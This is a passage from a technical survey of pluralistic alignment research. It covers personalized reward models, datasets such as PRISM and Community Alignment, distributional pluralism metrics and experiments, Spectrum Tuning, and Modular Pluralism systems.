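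Demographic information usually helped much less, even when the model received all of a person's recorded characteristics. The exception was the survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology are informative. When the researchers grouped people by profile instead, two clusters preserved 60% of the usable information about toxicity ratings. One cluster tolerated offensive language and the other was sensitive to possible harm. When they used four clusters, the clusters were spread almost evenly across demographic groups.

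Two details weaken the case that profiles represent people. In the moral dataset, ValuePrism, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, so the "raters" are not individuals. They also left for future work the question of whether people think their profiles represent them well. A profile can predict someone's ratings without describing that person's reasons, since several sets of values may fit the same ratings.

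### Reward models that infer the user

The standard reward model gives each response one score for everybody. A latent-variable model adds a hidden quantity z that stands for the user's tastes, and estimates it from the user's choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace the score r(y) with r(y, z):

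P(y preferred to y′ | z) = σ(r(y, z) − r(y′, z)).

One network, the encoder, reads a few comparisons from a user and returns a probability distribution q over possible values of z. The reward model then scores responses using a z drawn from that distribution. Training both together maximizes

average log P(recorded choice | z) − KL(q ‖ p),

where p is a fixed prior distribution over z. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second discourages the encoder from reading too much into a handful of choices. A new user answers a few survey questions, and the encoder estimates z without further training.

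*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) builds on the ideal-point model from psychology. Each user has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever of two responses is closer to it. PAL places each user's ideal point at a weighted average of K prototypes, a_i = w_i1 p_1 + … + w_iK p_K, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. All users share the prototypes, so for a new user the system needs to learn only the weights.

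For instance, answers might be placed on a line from 0 (very brief) to 2 (very detailed), with a prototype at each end. A user with weights 0.25 and 0.75 on these prototypes has an ideal point of 1.5. Responses at 0.5 and 1.5 have squared distances of 1 and 0 from that point, so the user picks the more detailed one with probability σ(1 − 0) = 73%, where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. For a user with the weights reversed, the ideal point is 0.5 and the probability is 27%. If both users shared a single score, the predicted probability would have to be about 50% for each.

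Both methods work very well on simulated users, but PAL hardly improved predictions of real people's choices. The table gives the percentage of preferences predicted correctly. The shared model is a standard reward model in the first two rows and PAL with a single prototype in the last two.

| Test | Users | Shared | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses, two kinds of user (Poddar and colleagues) | Simulated | 49.8 | 74.8 |
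| Chatbot responses, four kinds of user (Poddar and colleagues) | Simulated | 53.5 | 61.5 |
| Images with added color filters (PAL) | Partly simulated | 75.4 | 95.2 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (PAL) | Real | 59.3 | 59.7 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because the researchers kept only the pairs on which the two kinds of user disagreed, one choosing by helpfulness and the other by honesty. A single score can be right for only one of them on each pair, so it is bound to do about as well as guessing. The result shows that the encoder can distinguish two sharply different users, but not how often real users differ like this. The language experiments also tested only preference prediction. Poddar and colleagues trained policies on personalized rewards only in simulated robot tasks.

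Chen, Rege and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to the data. People who build preference datasets often give annotators strict instructions about what makes a response good, which suppresses their differences. In one dataset of image preferences, people who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time. This explanation is plausible, but an accuracy of 59% could also mean that PAL's small network misses real differences.

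Predicting one person's choices is arguably not pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as a related but separate field, because a system can suit each of its users without representing their disagreements. But a personalized model fits the roadmap's definition when the attribute a is a user's tastes, and the roadmap proposes customization as one use.

### PRISM and the data these methods need

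Most of these methods need several judgments from the same person, linked by an identifier. Many preference datasets pool everyone's choices instead. The best-known exception is PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 participants from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants first completed a survey about their backgrounds and how they wanted models to behave, and then rated the models' responses during live conversations. PRISM links the ratings to the survey answers, so researchers can compare what people say they want with what they choose.

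Participants started three types of conversation: on any topic, on their values, or on a controversial subject. Chen, Feng and colleagues used PRISM's prompts for SPICA but left out those from the first type, which were mostly simple requests for information. They also wrote new responses, since PRISM's came from existing models and didn't include what every group might want. Preference data in general has this limitation, since a participant who thinks all the responses are too liberal, for example, can only choose the least liberal one.

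PRISM covers many people but has little data on each. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues reduced it to one comparison per conversation, which left about 8,000 comparisons from 1,400 people, or fewer than six each on average, compared with about 70 answers per person in their political survey. In PAL's tests on simulated users, learning several prototypes from too few comparisons per user led to worse predictions than using one. PRISM participants also chose their own topics, so no two of them judged the same pair of responses in the reduced dataset. The data therefore show that people from different backgrounds rate different conversations differently, but it is harder to tell whether they would disagree about the same one.

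### Stereotyping

The most obvious objection to steering by group is that it produces stereotypes. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can "flatten" the people they are meant to represent. Model 2 in the abortion example did this by portraying an evenly divided religious group as almost unanimous in condemning abortion. Narrower groups, such as young religious women, partly help, but each division leaves fewer survey respondents in a group and makes the target less certain.

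Another reply is to drop group labels and describe the individual with a value profile. Demographics had weak predictive power in most of the datasets, which supports this approach. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse, since people can to some extent choose their values but not where they are born.

However, a profile is a guess, and it may reveal things that a person never chose to disclose. The researchers suggest letting people edit their profiles or write their own. No user could check a latent variable such as z, which is a list of numbers, so a written profile seems preferable even when it predicts a little less well.

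### Attributes that should be off limits

A model that people could steer to any attribute would write convincing hate speech for anyone who asked. Sorensen and colleagues therefore restrict the definition to an allowed set of attributes, A, and favor systems that people can steer to many attributes "within an acceptable range". They acknowledge that choosing which attributes to allow is as subjective as deciding which answers are reasonable.

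Weller and Barkett's second experiment, which used 1,000 historical German consumer credit decisions, is a harder case than hate speech. The estimated policy behind those decisions gave an applicant's sex and marital status about as much weight as housing or length of employment, and gave foreign-worker status only slightly less. Five language models relied less than the lender had on sex and marital status and on foreign-worker status. Explaining the lender's policy to the models moved all of them toward it, but none reached a similarity above 0.21, partly because they did not fully adopt its weights on protected attributes.

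This is a failure of fidelity, though it may be a good thing by the standards of modern discrimination law. Weller and Barkett reply that the same measurement can serve as an audit, because it exposes a policy that the lender may never have written down. That is useful, but someone must still decide whether the policy belongs in A, and a fidelity score doesn't help with that decision.

### Echo chambers

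Steering can also reinforce what a user already believes. Chen, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that tools built around each group's values could create "self-reinforcing echo chambers" and divide society further. They propose balancing such tools with a search for common ground, but don't say how. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues suggest that sorting people into a few broad clusters could limit excessive personalization, and that reading and editing a profile might lead people to reconsider their values.

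The risk of an echo chamber depends largely on who chooses the attribute. Users can use steerability to escape one by asking for the best case against their own position, and the roadmap lists deliberation among steerability's applications. The risk is greater when a system infers the attribute from past choices, as PAL and the method of Poddar and colleagues do, because the user may never learn that other people get different answers. Personalizing only style and level of detail would avoid much of the problem, but a reward model trained on overall preferences doesn't separate a taste for short answers from a taste for agreeable ones.

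There is little direct evidence on whether tailored answers harden users' opinions. SPICA's participants rated individual responses for appropriateness, and the other methods were tested on how well they predict people's judgments. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same users over months and compare them with people who used an untailored model.

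## Distributional pluralism and the effect of alignment training

Steering serves one perspective at a time. A researcher who wants to try out a survey on a simulated public needs every perspective at once, in the right proportions. Sorensen and colleagues call this property distributional pluralism and define it in two steps:

- The **reference population** G is the group of people whom the model should represent.
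- A model M is **distributionally pluralistic** with respect to G if, for a given prompt x, it is as likely to give response y as the members of G are.

A model M is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population G if it gives each response y to a prompt x as often as the population does, so that P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x) for every y. If 100 people asked about abortion, a model that matched Gallup's poll would call it acceptable about 49 times, call it wrong 41 times and take neither side 10 times. Testing a model for this property takes more than one answer, though each answer can be a single word.

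### Measuring the distance between people and models

Let P be the distribution of people's answers and Q the model's. The simplest measure of the gap is again total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. It is the share of the model's probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match. Many studies use the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, which compares P and Q with their average, R = ½(P + Q):

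JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ R) + ½ KL(Q ‖ R), where KL(P ‖ R) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/R(y)).

Comparing P with Q directly by KL divergence gives infinity if the model never gives an answer that some people chose. Comparing each of them with their average, R, avoids this problem. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and with base-2 logarithms both range from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

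The table extends a hypothetical example by Wu and Bodhwani to three models. The question is whether a city should have more car-free streets.

| | Yes | Yes, with exemptions | No | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 70% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Model 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model 3 | 42% | 36% | 22% | 0.28 | 0.24 |

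For model 1, the total variation is only ½ (0 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, even though the model never gives the answer that a tenth of residents chose. Model 2 has the same total variation but gives that answer as often as residents do. The Jensen-Shannon distance differs between these two models, but it is the same for model 1 and model 3, which more than doubles the minority's share. No single distance is enough to tell whether a view is missing from a model's answers, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend also reporting how a model treats rare answers.

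Some survey answers have a natural order. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives an example from OpinionQA, a dataset of about 1,500 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. When asked about more spending on education, 53.8% of respondents called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% said the government should not do it. A model that moved 10 percentage points from the first answer to the second would make a smaller mistake than one that moved them to the fourth. Total variation is 0.10 in both cases, but Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by the number of steps between answers, so it is 0.10 in the first case and 0.30 in the second.

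### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

Researchers also have to choose how to find Q, and the three common methods measure different things.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the prompt lists the options as A, B and C, a researcher can read off the probability of each letter. This takes little compute and no random sampling, but some models assign a letter more probability because of its position in the list. Much of the probability may also fall on text that isn't an answer. If a model gives 30% to "A", 20% to "B" and 50% to other words, researchers usually rescale the first two to 60% and 40%.

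Another method is to ask the question many times and count the answers. This method is closest to the definition and to what users see. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, and somebody has to sort free-text answers into categories.

Finally, a researcher can ask the model to state the percentages, which tests its knowledge of public opinion. A model could state Gallup's figures exactly and still call abortion acceptable every time someone asked for its view. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) use "estimation" for stating the percentages. They use "emulation" for producing a distribution through many separate answers, and only emulation satisfies the roadmap's definition.

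### Why alignment training might reduce pluralism

In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues hypothesized that alignment techniques can make a model less distributionally pluralistic with respect to internet users. Their reasoning starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −log q over the text, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

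Suppose 70% of the people who write a certain phrase follow it with "yes" and 30% with "no". If the model gives "yes" probability q, its average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The loss has its minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7 and rises to 1.39 at q = 0.99. Pretraining therefore penalizes overconfidence and pushes the model toward the proportions in its data. This holds only approximately, because a model may train on the same text several times and memorize it, and the surrounding text often indicates which answer follows.

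RLHF has no such tendency. In the abortion example, it turned a 54–46 split into 97–3 when β, the weight on reward, was 20. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that if every response expressing one view earns at least Δ more reward than every response expressing another, RLHF multiplies the odds of the first view over the second by at least e^(βΔ). The second view's probability therefore shrinks toward zero as β grows, however small the gap in reward. A 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* calls this kind of failure "preference collapse". Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, can have a similar effect. If each prompt has one target answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer every time.

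The hypothesis's reference population, people who write online, is not a random sample of any country, so a model that perfectly reproduced internet text about abortion could still be far from Gallup's figures. Tests of the hypothesis nevertheless compare models with survey respondents, because survey answers are available.

### The 2024 test

Sorensen and colleagues drew on two studies from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues used OpinionQA to compare two families of models, GPT-3 and Jurassic, with the American public, and found that the aligned versions resembled the public less than the unaligned ones did. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, which collects questions and answers from cross-national surveys. They tested only aligned models, which concentrated their probability on a few options, while people's answers were more spread out.

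The roadmap's own experiment compared pretrained models with aligned versions of them. It used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and a personality inventory of 120 statements, such as "Make friends easily", which people rate by how accurately each one describes them. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. Pretrained models don't reliably reply with a letter, so each prompt began with three sample questions and answers. The researchers ran five versions of the prompt with randomly chosen sample answers and averaged the results.

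The table shows some of the Jensen-Shannon distances between models and people, before and after alignment.

| Models | US opinions, before | US opinions, after | Inventory, before | Inventory, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

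The distance grew in every comparison except the one between OpenAI's models on the inventory, where it fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about this exception because OpenAI had withdrawn its original GPT-3 models. They could not find out how OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, or confirm that the older model they used was an unaligned version of it.

The entropy figures in the paper's appendix help to explain the pattern. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and is zero when one answer gets all of it. On GlobalOpinionQA, Americans' answers had an average entropy of 0.99. The pretrained models' answers were more evenly spread, with entropies from 1.19 to 1.40. Most of the aligned models were below the public, between 0.51 and 0.81, and only Alpaca, another descendant of LLaMA, was above it, at 1.15.

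The researchers then randomly shuffled each model's probabilities among the answers, which keeps the entropy the same but removes any information about which answers are popular. Shuffling raised Gemma's distance to US opinions from 0.36 to 0.45 before alignment and from 0.52 to 0.61 after it, so both versions' original probabilities contained some information about American opinion. But the gap between the two versions was 0.16 with or without shuffling, and the same is true of Llama 2 13B. This suggests that alignment moved these models away from US opinions mainly by putting too much probability on one answer, and much less by changing which answers were rated likely.

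### Tests on newer models

Grief-Albert and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with three pairs of open-weight models. They used 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey and targeted the public as a whole and six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, and a language model matched the answers to Pew's four options. For estimation, the models stated percentages. The table gives the average total variation distance from people's answers. Giving every option 25% would score 0.271.

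| Model | Sampled, pretrained | Sampled, post-trained | Stated, pretrained | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, made sampled answers much less like the public's, but it made stated percentages more accurate for two of the three models. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers could test only on stated percentages, had the lowest error, at 0.142. Developers who want an assistant to tell users how opinion divides may therefore have little reason to worry about post-training, even though it makes the model worse at simulating the public.

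The pretrained models' success at sampling is modest, though. By total variation, they were barely better than giving every option 25%, and beat that baseline in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it in 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance, which means that their misplaced probability usually fell on a neighboring answer. They also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, whereas the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Some of this contrast may come from the prompts, since the pretrained models continued an interview transcript and the post-trained ones were told to play a respondent. But the post-trained models also repeated themselves heavily, even at a temperature of 1.5, which should have made their answers more varied.

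A much larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. It calculated the probability each model assigned to the responses that individual people had given. Post-trained models did worse than their pretrained counterparts in almost every comparison. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the average effect of instruction tuning was small but grew with each generation, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

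Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation. If post-training only sharpened a model's probabilities, its best guess about each response would stay the same, but Binz and colleagues found that the best guesses also got worse. The losses were largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning. People make predictable mistakes in reasoning experiments, and post-training teaches models to avoid them, so a model that gives the right answer becomes a poorer predictor of people. This is a different problem from losing minority opinions, and few users would object to an assistant avoiding those mistakes.

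The 2024 hypothesis has therefore held up on newer open-weight models for token probabilities and sampled answers, but mostly failed for stated percentages. Outside researchers can't test it properly on the leading companies' best models, because the companies don't release the pretrained versions.

### Isolating the effect of one-sided training

Developers change many things at once during post-training, so comparing two released models cannot show which part of it reduced pluralism. Dierking and colleagues instead ran controlled experiments with questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side of each pair of values and tested them on held-out questions.

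Models trained on sample answers began choosing the favored side on nearly all held-out questions early in the first pass through the data. This happened even on topics the training questions didn't cover, and even when the model had first leaned the other way. RLHF and direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, produced the same kind of shift. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model made the trained models harder to steer.

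With enough training, the models also stopped following instructions to answer from the other side. Most of these failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested value. The researchers then trained the most affected Llama models to identify the values behind answers. Both this ability and steerability recovered from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their one-sided defaults. A developer could therefore accept a model's narrow default and still fix its inability to leave that default when instructed.

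The training signal in these experiments was deliberately extreme, usually with every example favoring the same side. The results show that one-sided training can cause both problems, but real preference data mix many values, so the results give little indication of how severe the problems are in ordinary chatbots.

### Spectrum Tuning

If the training objective causes the loss of spread, a different objective should be able to restore it. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested this by training models on data with many valid answers. They assembled over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources. Some contain one person's survey answers or chatbot preferences, and others contain interchangeable texts, such as poems in a certain format, or random draws from a known distribution. Each training step works as follows:

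1. Pick a task and take its description and a set of examples. An example has an output and sometimes an input, such as a survey question and a person's answer to it.
2. Put the examples in random order after the description. In a fifth of cases, leave the description out.
3. Have the model predict each output from everything before it, and compute the cross-entropy loss on the outputs only. Without a description, skip the first output, since nothing indicates what it should be.
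4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss. Go through the data only once, because repetition encourages memorization.

When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description and perhaps an input to go on. Many answers are possible, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs in the population. As more examples appear, the model can infer what kind of person or process produced them, and the same loss rewards it for adjusting its predictions to match.

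The researchers applied this method to three pretrained models and compared the results with the original models and with the developers' instruction-tuned versions. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' answers and people's answers on GlobalOpinionQA, which was not in the training data.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
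| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |

(These are divergences, so they look smaller than the distances in the 2024 test. A divergence of 0.27 corresponds to a distance of about 0.52.)

Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning beat its pretrained counterpart in 10 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. These figures understate its advantage because the researchers rescaled each model's probabilities to cover only valid answers. Before this rescaling, the pretrained models put about half of their probability on valid answers, while the Spectrum-tuned models put over 90% there.

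The tests on individuals again show overconfidence in the instruction-tuned models. When predicting a person's answers to the World Values Survey from that person's earlier answers, the pretrained Gemma was right 42.1% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 40.4%. But the average loss was 1.50 for the pretrained model and 4.10 for the instruction-tuned one, because when the instruction-tuned model was wrong, it had assigned far too little probability to the person's actual answer. With Spectrum Tuning, accuracy was 42.6% and the loss was 1.36.

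Sorensen, Newman and colleagues also tested variations of the training method. Computing the loss on only the first output matched populations as well as the full method, with an average divergence of 0.067 compared with 0.069, so the later examples matter mainly for other skills. Starting from the instruction-tuned models instead of the pretrained ones also gave 0.069, down from 0.228 before the extra training. Instruction tuning had evidently not erased the models' knowledge of how opinions vary, or had left enough for a fairly small dataset of about 39,000 sequences to restore it.

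Spectrum-tuned models cannot yet replace chatbots. On general tests of ability, they did about as well as pretrained models and usually worse than instruction-tuned ones. They often failed to follow precise instructions, such as to answer in five words. The researchers suggest that giving the best single answer and giving a faithful spread of answers may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

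Survey data alone can help too. Jo trained a very small Llama model on the proportions of people who chose each answer in OpinionQA. On questions held out from training, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing one better temperature for all questions, without any training, reduced it to 0.17 across the dataset. Part of the original error therefore came from the model's confidence, which temperature can correct, but changing the temperature cannot correct the order in which a model ranks the answers. Jo also found side effects, such as a loss of creativity in a model trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*.

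### Adding a target to RLHF

Dierking and colleagues try to keep RLHF and prevent the collapse. The developer specifies a target q, which is how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from it. If p_RLHF(s) is how often ordinary RLHF would express perspective s, the optimal policy expresses it with probability proportional to

p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α, where α = β/(β + η),

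and a smaller η means a stronger penalty. Suppose ordinary RLHF would give one side of an argument 90% of the time and the target is 50–50. With η equal to β, α is ½ and the result is 75–25. Among the responses that express the same perspective, the proportions stay as RLHF would have them, so the model still favors well-written answers over poor ones.

The penalty also limits the effect of increasing β. In the abortion example, with the 54–46 split as the target and η = 1, answer A's share would approach 59% as β grows, compared with 100% under ordinary RLHF. However, the developer chooses η, and a large value would still let A's share reach nearly 100%.

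The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses language models to judge which side each response takes. In two preliminary tests, it moved a model's stances on one pair of values closer to the target while training pushed the model toward one side of another pair. To reduce sampling, the method pools stances over all prompts involving a pair of values. A model could therefore meet a 50–50 target by always favoring individualism on questions about work and collectivism on questions about family. That would not satisfy the roadmap's definition, which applies to each prompt.

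### What models never offer, people cannot choose

RLHF also depends on which responses people get to compare. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' responses vary. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and asked each to choose among responses to 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. The researchers had written or edited three of the four responses to each prompt so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. They focused on two dimensions of the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and security ("survival") versus individual self-expression.

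People's average choices varied widely on both dimensions, with most people near the middle. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, all of them leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of the human participants scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. All the models had been released for general use, so the study cannot determine how much of this leaning is due to alignment training and how much to the text they learned from.

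Sampling several responses from a model, which is how developers usually build preference datasets, produced little variety in values. On average, only 15% of four-response sets included at least one response with traditional values, and 30% included at least one with survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably make the values more varied. But when the researchers asked a model to write all four responses at once and make them "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

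To test how the choice of candidate responses affects training, the researchers built new preference data from PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o chose the response closer to a given value, such as tradition, and Llama models were trained on its choices. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, barely moved the Llama models toward the value. When the responses were instead negatively correlated and came from a single model, the fine-tuned models were preferred to the original models in around 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the difference between the datasets.

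Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the same sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. It fills two gaps in PRISM. The typical participant made 67 comparisons, while PRISM's made 19, and for 2,582 prompts at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see whether they disagree. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The work makes distributional training on preference data more feasible, although the range of values still depends on what one model considers diverse.

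### Harmful majorities and random answers

A distributionally pluralistic model repeats common opinions most often, even when they are harmful. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism. Suppose a population splits 60–30–10 over three answers. If the developer excludes the 10% answer as unreasonable, the other two become 67% and 33%, and the model still roughly reflects the population. If the developer excludes the 60% answer, the others become 75% and 25%, and the model's total variation distance from the population is 0.60. The limit therefore works well when few people hold the harmful opinion, but excluding a majority opinion means abandoning distributional pluralism for that question.

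A model that matches a population's distribution of answers can also serve an individual user badly. Two people who ask it whether abortion is acceptable could get opposite answers by chance, and neither would learn that the other answer exists. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable in settings such as customer support. For advice on contested questions, it seems better to cover several views or report the percentages. Randomness is more defensible when a simulation needs it or when a formal rule sets the odds, as in maximal lotteries, a voting rule that returns probabilities instead of a single winner.

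### Choosing whom to match

Sorensen and colleagues leave open which population a general assistant should match, though the choice is clear for a model used to pilot a survey of Japanese voters. Matching the assistant's users would favor early adopters. Matching the world's population would give India and China together about a third of the weight, even when someone in Brazil asks about Brazilian politics. Matching each user's country would require the user's location, and a close match to a national average can still hide large errors about groups within the country.

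The choice of population made little practical difference in 2024, because the models were too inaccurate. The Jensen-Shannon distance between American and Japanese opinions on GlobalOpinionQA was 0.26, and the pretrained Gemma 7B's answers were farther from both, at 0.36 from American opinions and 0.33 from Japanese ones. Spectrum Tuning's best result on that dataset corresponds to a distance of roughly 0.28. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different prompts and countries, but models now seem accurate enough for the choice of population to matter.

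Opinions also change over time. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 with a 2019 survey, so they cannot tell how much of the error reflects real changes in opinion. Also, most of what people ask an assistant has never appeared in a survey. Nobody knows, for example, what share of any population would give each kind of advice about a difficult sister. For such prompts, a developer would have to collect the data first or do without a distributional target.

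## Combining the three forms and naming whose views count

The three forms require different responses to the same question. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a city deciding whether to expand car-free streets, where 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all three positions in every answer. A steerable model told to prioritize people with limited mobility has to reason from that priority, whichever position it leads to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives one position per answer and argues for keeping current access in 20% of its answers.

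No model can satisfy both the Overton and distributional definitions on this prompt. If it always lists all three positions, it never answers just "expand broadly", as half the residents would. If it gives one position at a time, in proportion to residents' views, each answer covers only a third of the Overton window. A resident who kept asking would need between six and seven answers, on average, to hear every position, and after ten answers would still have an 11% chance of not having heard the case for current access. The two definitions are compatible in the trivial case where everyone gives the same answer.

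The conflict matters less if developers reserve Overton pluralism for long responses, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest. A list of the positions with their percentages would probably help a resident most, but it still does not meet the distributional definition. Steerability conflicts with neither of the other two forms, because it only concerns what a model does when it receives an instruction. A developer who wants all three forms therefore needs a system with several modes.

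### Modular Pluralism

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built such a system within months of the roadmap, and three of them had also worked on the roadmap. It joins a main language model to six smaller "community models". Each of these is a copy of Mistral-7B, an open model, with further training on news or social media posts from the American left, center or right. All six write a comment on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

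- **Overton:** It reads all the comments and summarizes them in one answer.
- **Steerable:** It picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on that comment.
- **Distributional:** It computes the probability of each possible answer separately after reading each comment. The system then averages the results, weighting each community by its share of the population.

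Suppose there were only two communities, with 60% and 40% of the voters. If the main model gives "expand" a probability of 70% after reading the first comment and 20% after reading the second, the system gives it 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%.

The method needs only the main model's text and token probabilities, so it can work with a closed model that outsiders cannot retrain. Feng and colleagues compared it with the main model alone, with a prompt asking for diverse values, and with a router that consults only the most suitable community model. The table gives some results for main models that had already received alignment training.

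| Test | Llama 2 13B, best alternative | Llama 2 13B, Modular Pluralism | ChatGPT, best alternative | ChatGPT, Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a situation by a given value (accuracy) | 35.0% | 52.2% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Answering as an American demographic group (accuracy) | 45.6% | 50.8% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| Matching national opinion (Jensen-Shannon distance, lower is better) | 0.322 | 0.286 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

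For Overton pluralism, the researchers measured how many of the values listed in ValuePrism an answer reflected. With ChatGPT as the main model, the system covered 29%, about 1.5 times as many as the best alternative. But the main model used the community models' comments loosely. Across the models tested, the final answers reflected about half of the comments, and a third of the sentences contained material that was not in any comment.

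The match to national opinion improved most for the United States (by 26%) and least for Nigeria (by 9%), which is unsurprising because the community models had learned from mostly American sources. The distance to Nigerian opinion rose from 0.274 to 0.296 with the version of Llama 2 that had not gone through alignment training. Adding a community model trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%. The main attraction of a modular design is that a developer can fill a gap like this without retraining everything else. However, someone has to notice the gap first, because changing the weights on existing models cannot add a community that has no model.

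### What later tests found

The early results did not hold up well. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) collected health-related questions from several datasets, including three that Feng and colleagues had used. They tested the aligned versions of eight main models. For all eight, a prompt asking for pluralism covered more values than Modular Pluralism did. The main model with no special instructions also covered more values for seven of the eight. Prompting or the plain model usually did better on steerability too, while the distributional results were closer.

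Part of the Overton gap comes from the measure, which checks answers sentence by sentence and so favors long ones. With ChatGPT, the prompted answers averaged 11.6 sentences and Modular Pluralism's summaries 5.2. Human judges judged the summaries more favorably than GPT-4 did, but they didn't clearly prefer them either. The comparison is a hard test of a general system, since none of the community models specialized in health, but it is still a poor result for a method that runs six extra models for every answer.

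Two later systems kept the three ways of combining comments but replaced the community models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduces EthosAgents, which uses a language model to generate six personas for each question, such as a "Public Health Steward" whose core value is collective wellbeing. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) selects the six values most relevant to the question from a list of 31, which includes fairness, honor and karma. For each selected value, it adds a vector to a model's internal activations that pushes the model's comment toward that value. The table compares the systems on test cases from the original Modular Pluralism study, with Llama 2 13B as the main model.

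| System | Values covered | Steering accuracy | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism | 22.2% | 34.5% | 0.56 |
| EthosAgents | 30.0% | 37.7% | 0.38 |
| VISPA | 30.3% | 37.3% | 0.25 |

EthosAgents' lead may not come from better personas, because it wrote its personas and comments with models that were newer, and in some cases far larger, than Mistral-7B. VISPA's results are more impressive because its default helper has only 8 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues trained small models that need no helpers when they answer, though only for Overton pluralism.

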